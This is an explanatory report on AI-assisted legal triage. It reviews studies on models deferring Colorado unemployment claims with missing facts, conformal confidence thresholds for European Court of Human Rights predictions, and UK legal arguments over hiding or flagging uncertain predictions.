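Before delegating anything, a department could estimate this rate by running the triage on several hundred old agreements that its lawyers have independently colour-coded. Hidden recruitment bans may be so rare that none of these agreements contains one, so the department should also insert some, in varied wording, and count how many Claude misses. It should report the results for the altered agreements separately, because including them in the overall rate would make errors look more common than they are in the agreements the company receives.

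## Unemployment claims in Colorado: deferring when facts are missing

Anthropic's triage files contain no check for a missing schedule, but unemployment offices routinely have to track down missing facts. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems would hold back a decision on an unemployment claim when a decisive fact was missing. With an ordinary prompt, four systems did so in an average of only 15% of the incomplete cases. A method that makes the model list the legal requirements before deciding reached 89%, at least on the researchers' own test.

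Unemployment insurance in the United States temporarily pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. State officials called adjudicators decide who qualifies, using what the worker and the employer submit. Workers often don't know which facts matter legally, and an employer may write "misconduct" without describing what happened. When a necessary fact is missing, the adjudicator has to ask for it before deciding.

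### The 250 questions

The researchers, all at Stanford University, worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment. The department gave them its training materials and an internal guide that lists the facts adjudicators should establish for each kind of claim. The researchers used these materials to write 250 questions on Colorado law, covering resignations, dismissals for misconduct, availability for work and other issues. Of the 250 questions, 111 contain everything needed for an answer. The other 139, or 56%, are each missing one to four critical facts that the researchers withheld, so the right answer is "inconclusive".

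They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. Every system received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance with each question. The table shows the share of correct answers for each system and for SPEC, the researchers' own method, which runs on Sonnet 4.5.

| System | Prompt | Complete cases | Incomplete cases | All cases |
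|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Standard | 84% | 8% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 | Standard | 90% | 15% | 48% |
| GPT 5.2 | Standard | 85% | 30% | 54% |
| NotebookLM | Standard | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Explicit instructions | 90% | 44% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 | Explicit instructions | 88% | 65% | 75% |
| GPT 5.2 | Explicit instructions | 68% | 90% | 80% |
| SPEC | Its own | 89% | 89% | 89% |

Under the standard prompt, the models deferred correctly more often when a case lacked several facts than when it lacked one. GPT 5.2 deferred correctly in 70% of the cases that lacked four facts, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM did so in 7% of those that lacked only one. Sonnet 4.5 also declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

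Unchecked automated decisions have already harmed unemployment claimants in Michigan. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state unemployment agency's automated system, MiDAS, produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). Bridge Magazine reports that an internal state review of more than 20,000 fraud claims found a computer error rate of 93%. The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that it had imposed large penalties automatically, according to Bridge Michigan. The claimants won a $20 million settlement, after a wait of nearly nine years according to University of Michigan (2024). MiDAS was not a language model, but a language model that refuses claims without evidence could cause similar harm if nobody reviewed its decisions.

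### Missing facts and low confidence

Suppose a worker resigns after a pay cut and can receive benefits only if she objected to it, but her file doesn't record whether she did. Suppose also, for illustration, that 90% of people who resign over a pay cut have objected. A model that answered "eligible" with 90% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but the adjudicator would still have no evidence that this worker objected. If the system sent claims to a human only when confidence was below 85%, it would approve hers without asking whether she objected.

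Raising the threshold to 95% would stop this claim, but it would also stop complete claims in which the model has low confidence about how to apply a vague legal standard. Those claims need someone with good judgement, while the worker's claim, like the agreement with the missing schedule, needs someone to find the missing fact. A trigger for missing facts should therefore identify the fact, so that whoever receives the claim knows what to ask.

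Evidence law makes a similar distinction. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026), which takes the distinction from the evidence scholar Pardo, explains that relevance is a property of a single item of evidence, while sufficiency is a property of the whole record. A payslip showing the cut is relevant to the worker's claim, but even ten such payslips don't show that she objected.

A model's scores can help detect missing information if the model has to score the possibility that something is missing. In Demir's test with court opinions, the decision models gave a probability to "none of these" as well as to each holding. That probability was higher for an item without the right holding than for an item with it 73% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. The standard prompt in Colorado included no such option.

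### What explicit instructions changed

Under that prompt, each system had to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph", with no indication that a case might be undecidable. The 15% average therefore partly measures how well the systems followed the prompt. It gives adjudicators reason to be wary of the answers they get by typing a quick question into a chatbot, but it is weak evidence that the models cannot recognise a missing fact.

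Afane and colleagues gave three of the systems a second prompt that addresses much of this objection. It instructed them to check deadlines, thresholds and each statutory requirement, to assume nothing unstated, and to output "inconclusive" and name the missing facts when critical information was missing. However, it also instructed them to assume that the claimant was available for work and had earned enough to qualify unless the case indicated otherwise. Without that assumption, a strict reader could have called almost any of the 250 cases incomplete.

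The new prompt had the largest effect on GPT 5.2, which correctly deferred in about 83 more incomplete cases but decided about 19 fewer complete cases correctly. If the additional errors were requests for facts already provided, they would mostly mean delay for an agency. Afane and colleagues see a general trade-off between deciding and deferring, but the other two systems they tested support this less clearly. Gemini 3 decided only about two fewer complete cases correctly, and Sonnet 4.5 decided several more correctly.

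The trade-off is much clearer in their further experiments, but these all used GPT 5.2. They combined the explicit instructions with five established prompting techniques. Chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step, scored 87% on complete cases and 57% on incomplete ones. Adding an instruction to look for gaps lowered the first figure to 74% and raised the second to 87%. With tree-of-thoughts, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning, the same instruction cut accuracy on complete cases from 81% to 53% and raised it on incomplete ones from 64% to 96%. Rewording the prompt had much the same effect as moving a confidence threshold, but an office has no numerical setting to adjust and cannot predict how far a new sentence will shift the results.

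### SPEC and the pay-cut case

SPEC stands for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. It divides the work among several calls to a language model, which the researchers call agents, and it allows a decision only after one of them has reviewed the gaps. In the paper's notation, *R* is the set of legal requirements, *F* the facts stated in the case, and *G* the gaps:

*G* = { *r* in *R* : *F* does not satisfy *r* }.

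In one of the paper's cases, a worker resigns within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. Her employer says the cut is permanent and blames budget constraints. The usual local rate for the job is $32 to $38.

SPEC begins by extracting the passages on pay cuts verbatim from the department's guide, without drawing any conclusion. A planning step writes instructions for this kind of claim, and the first agent then turns the passages into a checklist. The cut must have been unreasonable, and the worker must have objected to it and not accepted the new terms. To judge reasonableness, the adjudicator has to consider the state of the economy, the employer's finances, whether the cut applied only to her or to everyone in the same class of job, and whether similar workers accepted it.

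The second agent looks for a stated fact to match each checklist item. If it finds one, it quotes the passage. If not, it marks the item as unaddressed and assesses whether the gap could change the outcome. Here the size of the cut and the local pay range are relevant to whether the cut was unreasonable, and the "budget constraints" are relevant to the employer's finances. But the case contains nothing about the worker's colleagues or any objection from her.

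The third agent reviews this work and can overrule it. The hardest question in this case is whether resigning within a week counts as objecting. Her resignation suggests that she didn't accept the new rate, but she may have left without mentioning it. SPEC allows reasonable inferences from stated facts but forbids filling in unstated ones, and reasonable people could disagree about whether treating her resignation as an objection is a reasonable inference. The safer result is "inconclusive", with a request to find out whether she objected before she left and whether the employer cut anyone else's pay.

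If she produces an email objecting to the cut, and the employer confirms that it reduced only her pay, the system can move to a decision. More facts will not settle whether a 29% cut was unreasonable, because that is a matter of judgement. An agency could reasonably escalate that question to an adjudicator even when the checklist is complete.

The formula needs some care because a requirement that the facts contradict also counts as unsatisfied. If the worker had accepted the new rate in writing, no facts would be missing and the adjudicator could refuse the claim. SPEC seems to handle most such cases, since it was right on 90% of cases where the claimant was clearly ineligible. An office that writes its own checklist should still mark contradicted requirements separately from unaddressed ones.

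Legal software of the 1980s and 1990s already worked from checklists like this. Experts encoded each rule as a decision tree, and the program stopped if it lacked a required fact. But the experts had to translate every provision by hand and redo the work when the law changed. In SPEC, the model writes the checklist from the agency's guide, which saves that labour, but the model may leave out a requirement.

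### Taking SPEC apart

Afane and colleagues also tested simpler versions of SPEC. When one agent did all three jobs in a single pass, accuracy on incomplete cases fell from 89% to 75%. Merging the first two agents gave 73%, and merging the second and third gave 70%. Replacing the tailored instructions with fixed ones gave 83%. Accuracy on complete cases stayed between 83% and 86%.

The researchers conclude that the separate review contributes most. However, the difference between 70% and 75% is only seven cases out of 139, too few to rank the three agents reliably. In the earlier table, Sonnet 4.5 with explicit instructions deferred correctly in 44% of incomplete cases, compared with 75% as a single SPEC agent. About two-thirds of the improvement came without dividing the work among agents. The checklist probably accounts for much of that gain, although the single agent also kept SPEC's retrieval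 step and tailored instructions. An office that can't afford several model calls for each claim could start with a checklist in one prompt.

SPEC's balance between the two kinds of case also depends on the model. It scored 89% on both with Sonnet 4.5, but it decided too readily with Gemini 3 and deferred too readily with GPT 5.2.

### How well the 89% would hold up in practice

A system that answered "inconclusive" to every question would score 56% on this test, higher than the best system under the standard prompt, which scored 54% overall. Overall accuracy depends heavily on how many cases are incomplete, so the separate columns are much more useful.

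Real claims may be incomplete more often. In an earlier trial with the same department, adjudicators asked for more facts in 87% of claims (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). Afane and colleagues infer from this that SPEC's advantage over other methods would probably be larger in practice. That is right for the standard prompts. But if 87% of claims were incomplete and the accuracy rates stayed the same, GPT 5.2 with explicit instructions would score 87%, and SPEC's lead over it would shrink from nine points to two. Tree-of-thoughts with the gap instruction would score 90% and overtake SPEC. Always answering "inconclusive" would score 87%.

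The 87% figure is a rough guide. The trial covered only claims that began as resignations, whereas an undisputed layoff may need no further facts. The researchers also stratified their sample partly by whether the department had originally asked for more facts, and the eight adjudicators were not a random selection.

Selective risk is a harder test for SPEC. Of 1,000 claims with that mix, 870 would be incomplete, and SPEC would decide about 96 of them too early. It would correctly decide about 116 of the 130 complete claims. About 45% of these 212 decisions would therefore lack a necessary fact, even though SPEC handled 89% of claims correctly. Some of the premature decisions might be right, but the agency could not know which. At these rates, SPEC could help an adjudicator find gaps but shouldn't issue decisions without human review.

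The test cases were also simpler than real files. The researchers removed facts from complete scenarios, so the gaps were clear-cut. In a real file, an employer might write that the worker "seemed fine with the new rate", while she claims to have complained to a supervisor who has since left. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that real files contain ambiguous facts, conflicting accounts and disputes over which facts matter, and they recommend testing SPEC on actual claims. They also don't report testing SPEC on questions held out from its development, so its instructions may fit these 250 questions better than new ones.

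No independent replication of the study has been found. The study's questions and code are public, but the department's guide is not. Anyone who repeats the test without the guide would have to draw the requirements from the statutes or another guide, so a lower score might reflect the missing guide rather than a fault in SPEC.

### Newer models and people's own omissions

Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 date from late 2025. The closest test of newer models comes from Chinese civil law. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built two consultations from each of 432 court judgments, one complete and one lacking details that the court's decision depended on. It told each model to predict the verdict if the facts were clear and to ask a question if they were not. It then scored how well each model distinguished complete consultations from incomplete ones, on a scale where random guessing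 gets about 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.72, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.71 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.70.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the Colorado percentages, but they make it unlikely that newer models have solved the problem. Even when the prompt required a question, Opus 5 asked a useful one within two attempts in only 74% of the incomplete consultations. Zhang and colleagues designed their prompt to favour asking too much over deciding too early, so an agency using a similar prompt can expect needless questions.

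The study includes a small experiment on what people leave out when no one prompts them. Eight law students and eight students without legal training read about a real case for two minutes, then described it from memory as if asking for advice. The law students included 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%, in descriptions of similar length. Memory explains some of the omissions, but both groups relied on it. People who don't know the law probably leave out the decisive fact because they don't know it matters. Models may then assume the missing facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a study in which models did this and went on to give an answer 41.1% of the time.

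Asking the right questions is a separate skill from recognising that a fact is missing. In *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 26 models interviewed simulated clients in cases drawn from Chinese and American judgments. The best model, GPT-5.5, gathered 84% of the facts experts had listed, but met only 58% of their requirements for follow-up and verification questions. Clients may simply have volunteered many of those facts. Models did worse with the clients who most need to be asked, those who were reluctant to elaborate or who deferred to the lawyer.

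In Colorado, naming the missing fact helps only if the adjudicator then asks better questions or works faster. Afane and colleagues did not test SPEC with adjudicators, but Magesh and colleagues tested a related tool in the earlier trial. Eight adjudicators wrote follow-up questions for 200 old claims, alternating weeks with and without a small language model that suggested topics and drafted questions. All eight called the tool useful, but reviewers who didn't know which questionnaires had been written with it showed no clear preference for those questionnaires. The tool saved an average of four seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

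Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers had preferred other adjudicators' unaided questionnaires to theirs, but that preference disappeared when the two had the tool. With only two people, identified by their own survey answers, this is weak evidence that a list of missing facts helps those who tend to overlook such facts. A trial of SPEC could test this by giving its list to new adjudicators and counting how often they have to contact the claimant a second time.

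## Human rights cases: setting a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee

Even when a checklist shows that a file is complete, the model may apply the law wrongly, so the file may still need a lawyer. To catch such errors, an office needs a confidence score and a threshold below which cases go to a lawyer, but raw scores are often too poorly calibrated for this. Saka tested a way to set the threshold from past results, with a statistical guarantee, on 1,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have breached the European Convention on Human Rights. At a 95% target, the tuned system decided only 14% of the cases and left the rest to a lawyer. It was right in 96.8% of the cases it decided.

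The cases come from a public benchmark, *LexGLUE* (2021). Each one lists the facts in numbered paragraphs, about 20 to 25 on average, and the system predicts whether the Court found at least one violation. A model first gives each paragraph a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly it points to a violation, and a formula then combines the scores into one probability for the case. To score the paragraphs, Saka compared Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and a simple statistical model that only counts words and short phrases.

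### Conformal prediction with 19 cases

Conformal prediction uses old cases with known outcomes to decide when a system may commit to an answer. Suppose an office has 19 such cases, none of which the model saw in training. For each case, the office takes the probability that the model gave to the true outcome and subtracts it from 1. If the Court found a violation and the model had given that outcome 70%, the result is 0.30. A high result means that the model did badly on that case. The office sorts the 19 results from smallest to largest and, for a 90% target, takes the one at position

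(19 + 1) × 0.90 = 18.

For *n* calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate α, the general rule in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) is to take position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose the 18th smallest result is 0.62. In a new case, the model gives "violation" 75% and "no violation" 25%, so the two labels score 0.25 and 0.75. The system removes "no violation" because its score is above 0.62, and proceeds with "violation", the only label left. In another case, the model gives 55% and 45%, so the labels score 0.45 and 0.55. Both scores are below 0.62, so both labels stay and the case goes to a lawyer for review. With a limit of 0.62, the lawyer receives every case to which the model gives a violation probability between 38% and 62%.

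The method works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones and the office sorts all 20 results together, the new result is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions. It therefore has an 18 in 20 (90%) chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case the true outcome stays on the list. A 95% target would require using the largest of the 19 old results as the threshold, and a 99% target would require at least 99 calibration cases.

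Saka's version is risky when the limit is below 0.5. A case near 50–50 can then lose both labels, and Saka restores the more likely one, so the system proceeds even though the model is very unsure. An office should send such cases to a lawyer.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over all new cases, including those that go to review. A list with both labels always contains the true outcome, so every miss occurs in a case the system decides alone. If 60 of 100 cases go to a lawyer, the 10 permitted misses can all fall among the other 40, and a quarter of the automated decisions would be wrong. Saka's untuned system came close to this worst case at a 95% target, when it decided 29% of the cases and got 85.9% of those right. Its wrong decisions made up 3.8% of all cases, so the guarantee held even though one automated decision in seven was wrong.

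An average can also hide a failure on one kind of case. By Saka's count, the Court found a violation in 89.8% of the cases. A program that always answered "violation" would therefore almost meet a 90% target but be wrong in every case the state won.

The remedy is to calculate a separate limit for each outcome, using past cases with a violation for one and past cases without a violation for the other. The guarantee then holds on average within each outcome, but each outcome needs its own calibration cases. If one case in ten has no violation, an office needs about 190 cases to find 19 without a violation. The guarantee still does not extend to a particular applicant, country or article of the Convention.

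### How combining the scores damaged them

In one of the 1,000 cases, an elderly man had a child with a married woman and saw the child regularly until the mother tried to take the child abroad. The domestic courts rejected his paternity claim because he had filed it too late, without considering why he had waited or what was best for the child. The Court found a violation. Opus 4.8's scores for the nine paragraphs, from lowest to highest, were 0.56, 0.58, 0.70, 0.70, 0.81, 0.91, 0.92, 0.97 and 0.97. The three highest were for paragraphs about the domestic courts' rejection of the claim. Its estimate for the whole case was 70%, and the average of the nine scores is 79%.

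Saka also combined them with Bayes' rule, which starts from the odds in past cases and multiplies them by a factor for each new piece of evidence. A violation rate of 89.8% gives starting odds of 8.8 to 1. The formula treats that rate as the neutral score, so a paragraph at 0.70 counts against a violation:

(0.70 / 0.30) / (0.898 / 0.102) = 0.27.

The nine factors multiply to about 0.0156. The odds fall to 8.8 × 0.0156 = 0.137, or a probability of 12%, so the system would have confidently predicted the wrong outcome. With an assumed violation rate of 50%, the same nine scores would give a probability above 99.9999%. The result changes so much because the formula counts nine paragraphs about one dispute as nine independent pieces of evidence and repeats any error in the neutral point nine times.

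On a sample of 200 cases, half of them with a violation, combining the scores with Bayes' rule and a related method more than doubled the average gap between confidence and accuracy for both language models, to about 46 percentage points. A plain average left Opus 4.8's gap at its original 16 points. Combining the scores also did not improve the ranking of cases. GPT-5.5's own estimate for the whole case ranked the sample best, and the word-count model did nearly as well.

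Saka blames the mismatch between the 89.8% in the formula and the 50% in the sample, and says that it pulls results towards "violation". But the paternity case shows a pull away from "violation", as does a later passage in the same paper, where the uncorrected formula gave 96% of cases a violation probability of 0.000.

The tuned system weakens each factor according to the number of paragraphs. For nine paragraphs, it takes the cube root of the factors' product, which brings the paternity case back to 69%. It then recalibrates the result, starting with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number fitted to cases with known outcomes. If that number is 3, a confidence of 99% becomes 82% and one of 60% becomes 53%. Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence but never moves a case across 50%, so on its own it would have left the paternity case on the wrong side.

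### An upper limit on the errors

An office mostly wants to know how often the automated decisions are wrong, which the conformal guarantee does not cover. Saka therefore adds an upper confidence limit on that error rate. Suppose a lawyer checks *n* automated decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *r*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

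*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

To show that the error rate is below 5%, the office needs 59 cases without an error. If the lawyer finds one error, it needs 93 cases, and if she finds two, it needs 124. By the same formula, the manufacturer needed 400 agreements without an error for its stricter limit of 0.75%.

Saka's system searches for the thresholds that automate the most cases while keeping this limit below the chosen level for each outcome separately. Separate thresholds make sense because the two mistakes have different consequences. A firm may turn away someone with a good claim if it wrongly predicts "no violation", or spend months on a hopeless one if it wrongly predicts "violation".

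To test the system, Saka split the 1,000 cases randomly in half 200 times, each time setting the thresholds on one half and measuring the results on the other. The last row of the table, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of errors that lawyers would have caught if the system had sent them the same number of cases at random.

| | Untuned, 95% target | Tuned, 95% target | Untuned, 90% target | Tuned, 90% target |
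|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases automated | 29% | 14% | 52% | 20% |
| Accuracy on automated cases | 85.9% | 96.8% | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Escaped errors, share of all cases | 3.8% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Errors caught | 72.1% | 96.3% | 51.9% | 92.5% |
| Errors caught by random selection | 71% | 86% | 48% | 80% |

Of 1,000 cases at the 95% target, the tuned system would decide 140, getting four or five wrong, and send the other 860 to a lawyer. The figures imply that it would have been wrong in roughly 130 of those 860, so about 730 would be escalated needlessly.

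The 96.3% is less impressive given that random selection would catch 86% of errors, because the system sends nearly everything to a lawyer. The tuned system is still useful, since it made only four or five errors, while always answering "violation" on 140 random cases would produce about 14, by Saka's violation rate. The untuned system is a weak baseline because it caught hardly more errors than chance and was less accurate than always answering "violation".

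These results are also limited evidence about language models, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored only the 200-case sample, so the figures for 1,000 cases must come from the word-count model. On the smaller sample, Saka reports that combining the paragraph scores made Opus 4.8 safer, because escaped errors fell from 7.3% to 4.7% of all cases. But the share of cases it decided alone fell much further, from 51% to about 21%, so the error rate among those decisions rose from about 14% to 22%. GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern. An office that looked only at escaped errors as a share of all cases would have chosen the system whose decisions were less reliable.

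### The limit failed for the rare outcome

A 95% limit should fail in at most 5% of the splits. It failed in 1.5% for violations, the common outcome, and in 46% for cases without a violation. Saka acknowledges the high failure rate and attributes it to the small number of cases without a violation.

That is probably the main cause. Half of the data is 500 cases, and the system automates about 70 of them. A 5% limit for both outcomes requires 59 error-free decisions for each, so a typical split has too few automated cases to support it. The search for thresholds may also contribute, since a program that tries many thresholds and keeps the one that automates the most cases will sometimes pick one that met the limit on the calibration half only by chance. Some of the failures may be noise in the other half. If the true error rate is 3% and only 15 cases of the rare kind are automated, there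 is a 37% chance of at least one error, and one error in 15 exceeds 5%.

Two other figures in the paper are inconsistent with each other. Saka writes that about 25 rare cases without an error still allow a limit of 7%, but the formula gives 11%, and a limit of 7% would require 41 such cases. The evidence for the rare outcome is therefore weaker than Saka suggests.

Saka also puts the number of rare cases, those without a violation, at about 75 in each half, but a violation rate of 89.8% implies 51. The 89.8% may be wrong. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, count 914 cases without a violation label among the benchmark's 9,000 training cases, the same 10.2% that Saka gives for the test cases. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*,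 find 135 cases without a violation among the underlying dataset's 1,000 test cases, or about 68 in each half. The benchmark labels only ten articles, so a few more cases may count as having no violation there, which would bring the number close to 75. Always answering "violation" would then be right about 85% or 86% of the time, about as often as the untuned system.

Neither discrepancy accounts for the 46%. Saka recommends collecting more cases or accepting a looser target for the rare outcome. An office that can do neither can take the simpler option of sending every "no violation" prediction to a lawyer until it has enough checked examples.

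Saka works for JudicialMind, which builds AI agents for law firms and corporate legal departments, and so has a commercial interest in automated triage. The paper still reports several failures, including that its combined scores predict no better than one language model used directly. The cases are public, so other researchers can repeat the test.

### Automating more than 14% of the cases

A confidence score that better separates right answers from wrong ones would let the system decide more cases under the same limit. Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, looked for such scores using cases from the same court. They trained five small language models in four ways and measured confidence by four methods, which gave 80 combinations for each of three tasks. (Saka cites the study but credits it to Wang in the reference list.)

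The usual method takes the model's probability for its answer as its confidence. Monte Carlo dropout did better on all three tasks. It runs the model many times on the same case, each time with random parts of the network switched off, and bases the confidence on the probabilities from all the runs, which takes more computation. Penalizing the model during training for being more confident in wrong answers than in right ones also helped, without reducing accuracy. The largest model was more accurate than its smaller version but overconfident on the two harder tasks. A model trained on Indian and American law was less accurate than a general-purpose one, but its confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

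Santosh and colleagues measure how the error rate changes as the model answers fewer questions, but they do not set a certified limit. They treat each article of the Convention as a separate question, whereas Saka asks only whether there was any violation. Separate answers would be more useful to a lawyer, since a model might have high confidence about the right to a fair trial and low confidence about discrimination in the same case. But certifying them would be harder because each article would need its own checked cases, and the Court rarely finds a breach of some articles.

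The other route is to add a second model. In the cascade that Saka proposes, the word-count model classifies every case at almost no cost. Cases it is uncertain about go to a large language model, which scores only the decisive paragraphs if the case is long. Cases that are still uncertain go to a lawyer. If the large model costs 0.50 a case and a lawyer's review costs 150 (both invented figures), the second step pays for itself when the large model safely spares the lawyer one case in 300.

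The saving matters less than the added errors. If the large model decided 100 of the 860 remaining cases and got 5% wrong, the escaped errors would roughly double, from four or five to nine or ten. The office would also have to set the large model's threshold using cases the first model had deferred, because these are harder than average and a threshold based on ordinary cases would be too lenient. Saka cites other research that shows how to preserve a conformal guarantee through a cascade.

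Saka did not test the cascade, and one of the paper's results gives reason to doubt that it would help much. On the 200-case sample, Opus 4.8 could sustain 95% accuracy on only 2% of cases when its own probability was used as the confidence score, compared with 42% for the word-count model with combined scores. These figures are rough because the scores were adjusted on the same 200 cases, but they don't suggest that the large model would resolve many of the cases the cheap model could not. A firm could check by running the large model on a few hundred of those unresolved cases whose outcomes it already knows.

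### When the law or the caseload changes

Both guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. The 200 random splits could not test this assumption because they only reshuffled judgments from 2017 to 2019. The court's mix of cases had already changed by then. El Kacemi and colleagues report that 52% of the benchmark's training cases, from 2001 to 2016, involved a breach of Article 6, the right to a fair trial, compared with 30% of the test cases. The share for Article 10, on freedom of expression, rose from 3.2% to 7.7%.

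Such a shift matters because the chance of a violation differs by article. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that the Court found a violation in 85% of the training cases where applicants alleged a breach of Article 6, but in only 31% of those where they alleged discrimination under Article 14.

A change in the violation rate can make a threshold much less reliable. Suppose all of the tuned system's automated decisions were "violation" and 3.2% of them were wrong, in a caseload with 89.8% violations. If the violation rate fell to 66% and the system treated each kind of case as before, about 13% of its automated decisions would be wrong. Nobody would notice without checking outcomes, because the scores and the threshold would be the same. A rate of 66% is realistic: *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction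 in English* (2019) gives it as the approximate rate in the Court's public database. Namazov and colleagues found that many of the "non-violations" in that study's dataset were really inadmissible cases, which the Court had rejected without examining the merits, so the rate an office sees depends heavily on which cases it counts.

The benchmark differs even more from the cases a lawyer sees when assessing new clients. Almost all of its cases are admissible, while the Court declares around 90% of applications inadmissible. Court staff also write the facts section over the course of the proceedings and finish it only once the outcome is known, so its wording may hint at the result. When Santosh and colleagues listed words that helped predict violations, their legal expert judged some of them, such as "second", "within" and "hearing", to have no legal relevance by themselves. The word-count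 model could easily depend on such words, which would appear in a different pattern in a client's own account. A threshold set on the benchmark therefore carries no guarantee for new clients' cases, where a firm would most want a prediction.

A change in the law can be harder to detect than a change in the caseload. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) points out that the Court's decisions rely heavily on earlier case law, which the facts do not include. If the Court overruled a precedent, the facts of new cases could look just like those of earlier ones, so monitoring the incoming text would not reveal the change. The model would give the same answer as before, with the same confidence. Someone who keeps up with changes in the law has to switch off automation for the affected cases until the office has checked enough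 new ones.

How long that takes depends on how soon the office learns the right answers. The manufacturer's legal department receives 1,000 agreements a month, and its lawyer can decide the correct reading of each the same day, so the department could collect 59 checked examples within a week. A human rights application can take years to reach judgment, so a firm that waits for the Court's outcomes will always be calibrating on old law and may never collect enough recent cases to certify a threshold.

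## Hiding an uncertain prediction or showing it with a warning

Once a case meets the threshold for referral to a lawyer, the office must decide whether to withhold the model's prediction from her or show it with a warning that the model is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two choices under UK law and finds the warning easier to defend. Some experiments favour withholding the prediction because doing so reduces automation bias.

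### Measuring uncertainty with entropy

Sargeant and colleagues consider a model that advises a person who makes every decision, such as whether to grant a loan. When the model is certain enough, the person sees its prediction. Otherwise the system either hides the prediction, which they call selective abstention, or shows it with a yellow flag, which they call selective friction.

They measure uncertainty by entropy. For a prediction with two possible outcomes, where *q* is the probability of one of them, the formula is

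*H* = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

With two possible outcomes, entropy is 0 when the model gives one outcome 100%, and 1 when it gives each 50%. For a 90% prediction it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47, and for a 70% prediction it is 0.88. If the threshold were 0.8 (an invented figure), the system would show the 90% prediction as usual and hide or flag the 70% one. Entropy is above 0.8 whenever the more likely outcome has a probability below about 76%, so this threshold is equivalent to a confidence threshold of about 76%.

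### The legal argument for showing the prediction

The paper applies the choice to two hypothetical models, one predicting whether a borrower will default and the other whether an offender will reoffend. A lender may have few or incomplete records for borrowers from some groups, which tends to make the model less certain about those applicants. A uniform uncertainty threshold then flags them more often. If the system hides uncertain predictions, a loan officer reviews their applications without the model, which takes longer and depends more on which officer gets the file. Two people equally likely to repay can go through different processes because the model has less data on one of them.

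The Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Reducing wrong decisions is a plausible aim, but the lender would also have to show that hiding predictions was reasonably necessary when it could have recalibrated the model, set separate thresholds for different groups or flagged uncertain predictions. Sargeant and colleagues think a flag is more likely to be proportionate because it keeps everyone in the same process and does not discard the prediction.

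They accept that the flag is not always safe. A loan officer might see a flag on a favourable prediction and refuse the loan out of prejudice or an aversion to uncertainty. They cite research in which most human overrides of an algorithm were either no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged. The proportionality argument also depends on the flag reducing errors about as well as hiding the prediction does, which experiments would need to test.

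Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK data protection law has let organisations make most significant decisions about people by software alone, provided that the person can get information, respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement". A lender that shows its staff uncertain predictions with a warning could claim meaningful involvement and avoid the safeguards, even if the staff approve nearly everything. If the uncertain predictions are hidden, staff have to think about those cases, but they may still approve the confident predictions without reading the file. Sargeant and colleagues consider the legal position unsettled.

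### What carries over to legal work

Neither case involves law-firm work, and the paper contains no experiment. Race and sex don't apply to a confidentiality agreement between two companies, so the equality argument hardly affects the manufacturer's legal department. It matters more when a system sorts people, for example when a law firm or advice charity decides which clients to take on.

The lender's staff decide every application, so flagging a prediction as uncertain sends nobody to a separate queue. A flag loses this advantage in an escalation system, where cases above the confidence threshold skip the lawyer and uncertain ones wait for her whether or not she will see the prediction. Suppose a charity's system escalates 15% of applications from long-settled residents and 45% of those from recent arrivals, and a lawyer's review takes 20 working days (all invented figures). Escalation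 then adds an average of three working days for residents and nine for recent arrivals. Showing the lawyer the prediction does little to reduce that difference, but hiring another reviewer or recalibrating the model for recent arrivals might.

Escalation may be the better treatment, since the applicant may have wanted a lawyer's attention. If the model is overconfident about recent arrivals, the system will escalate too few of their cases, and they will get wrong answers quickly. The charity therefore needs to compare error rates among unescalated cases, as well as escalation rates and waiting times. Public bodies have a stronger duty to investigate. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, although nobody had proved that it was.

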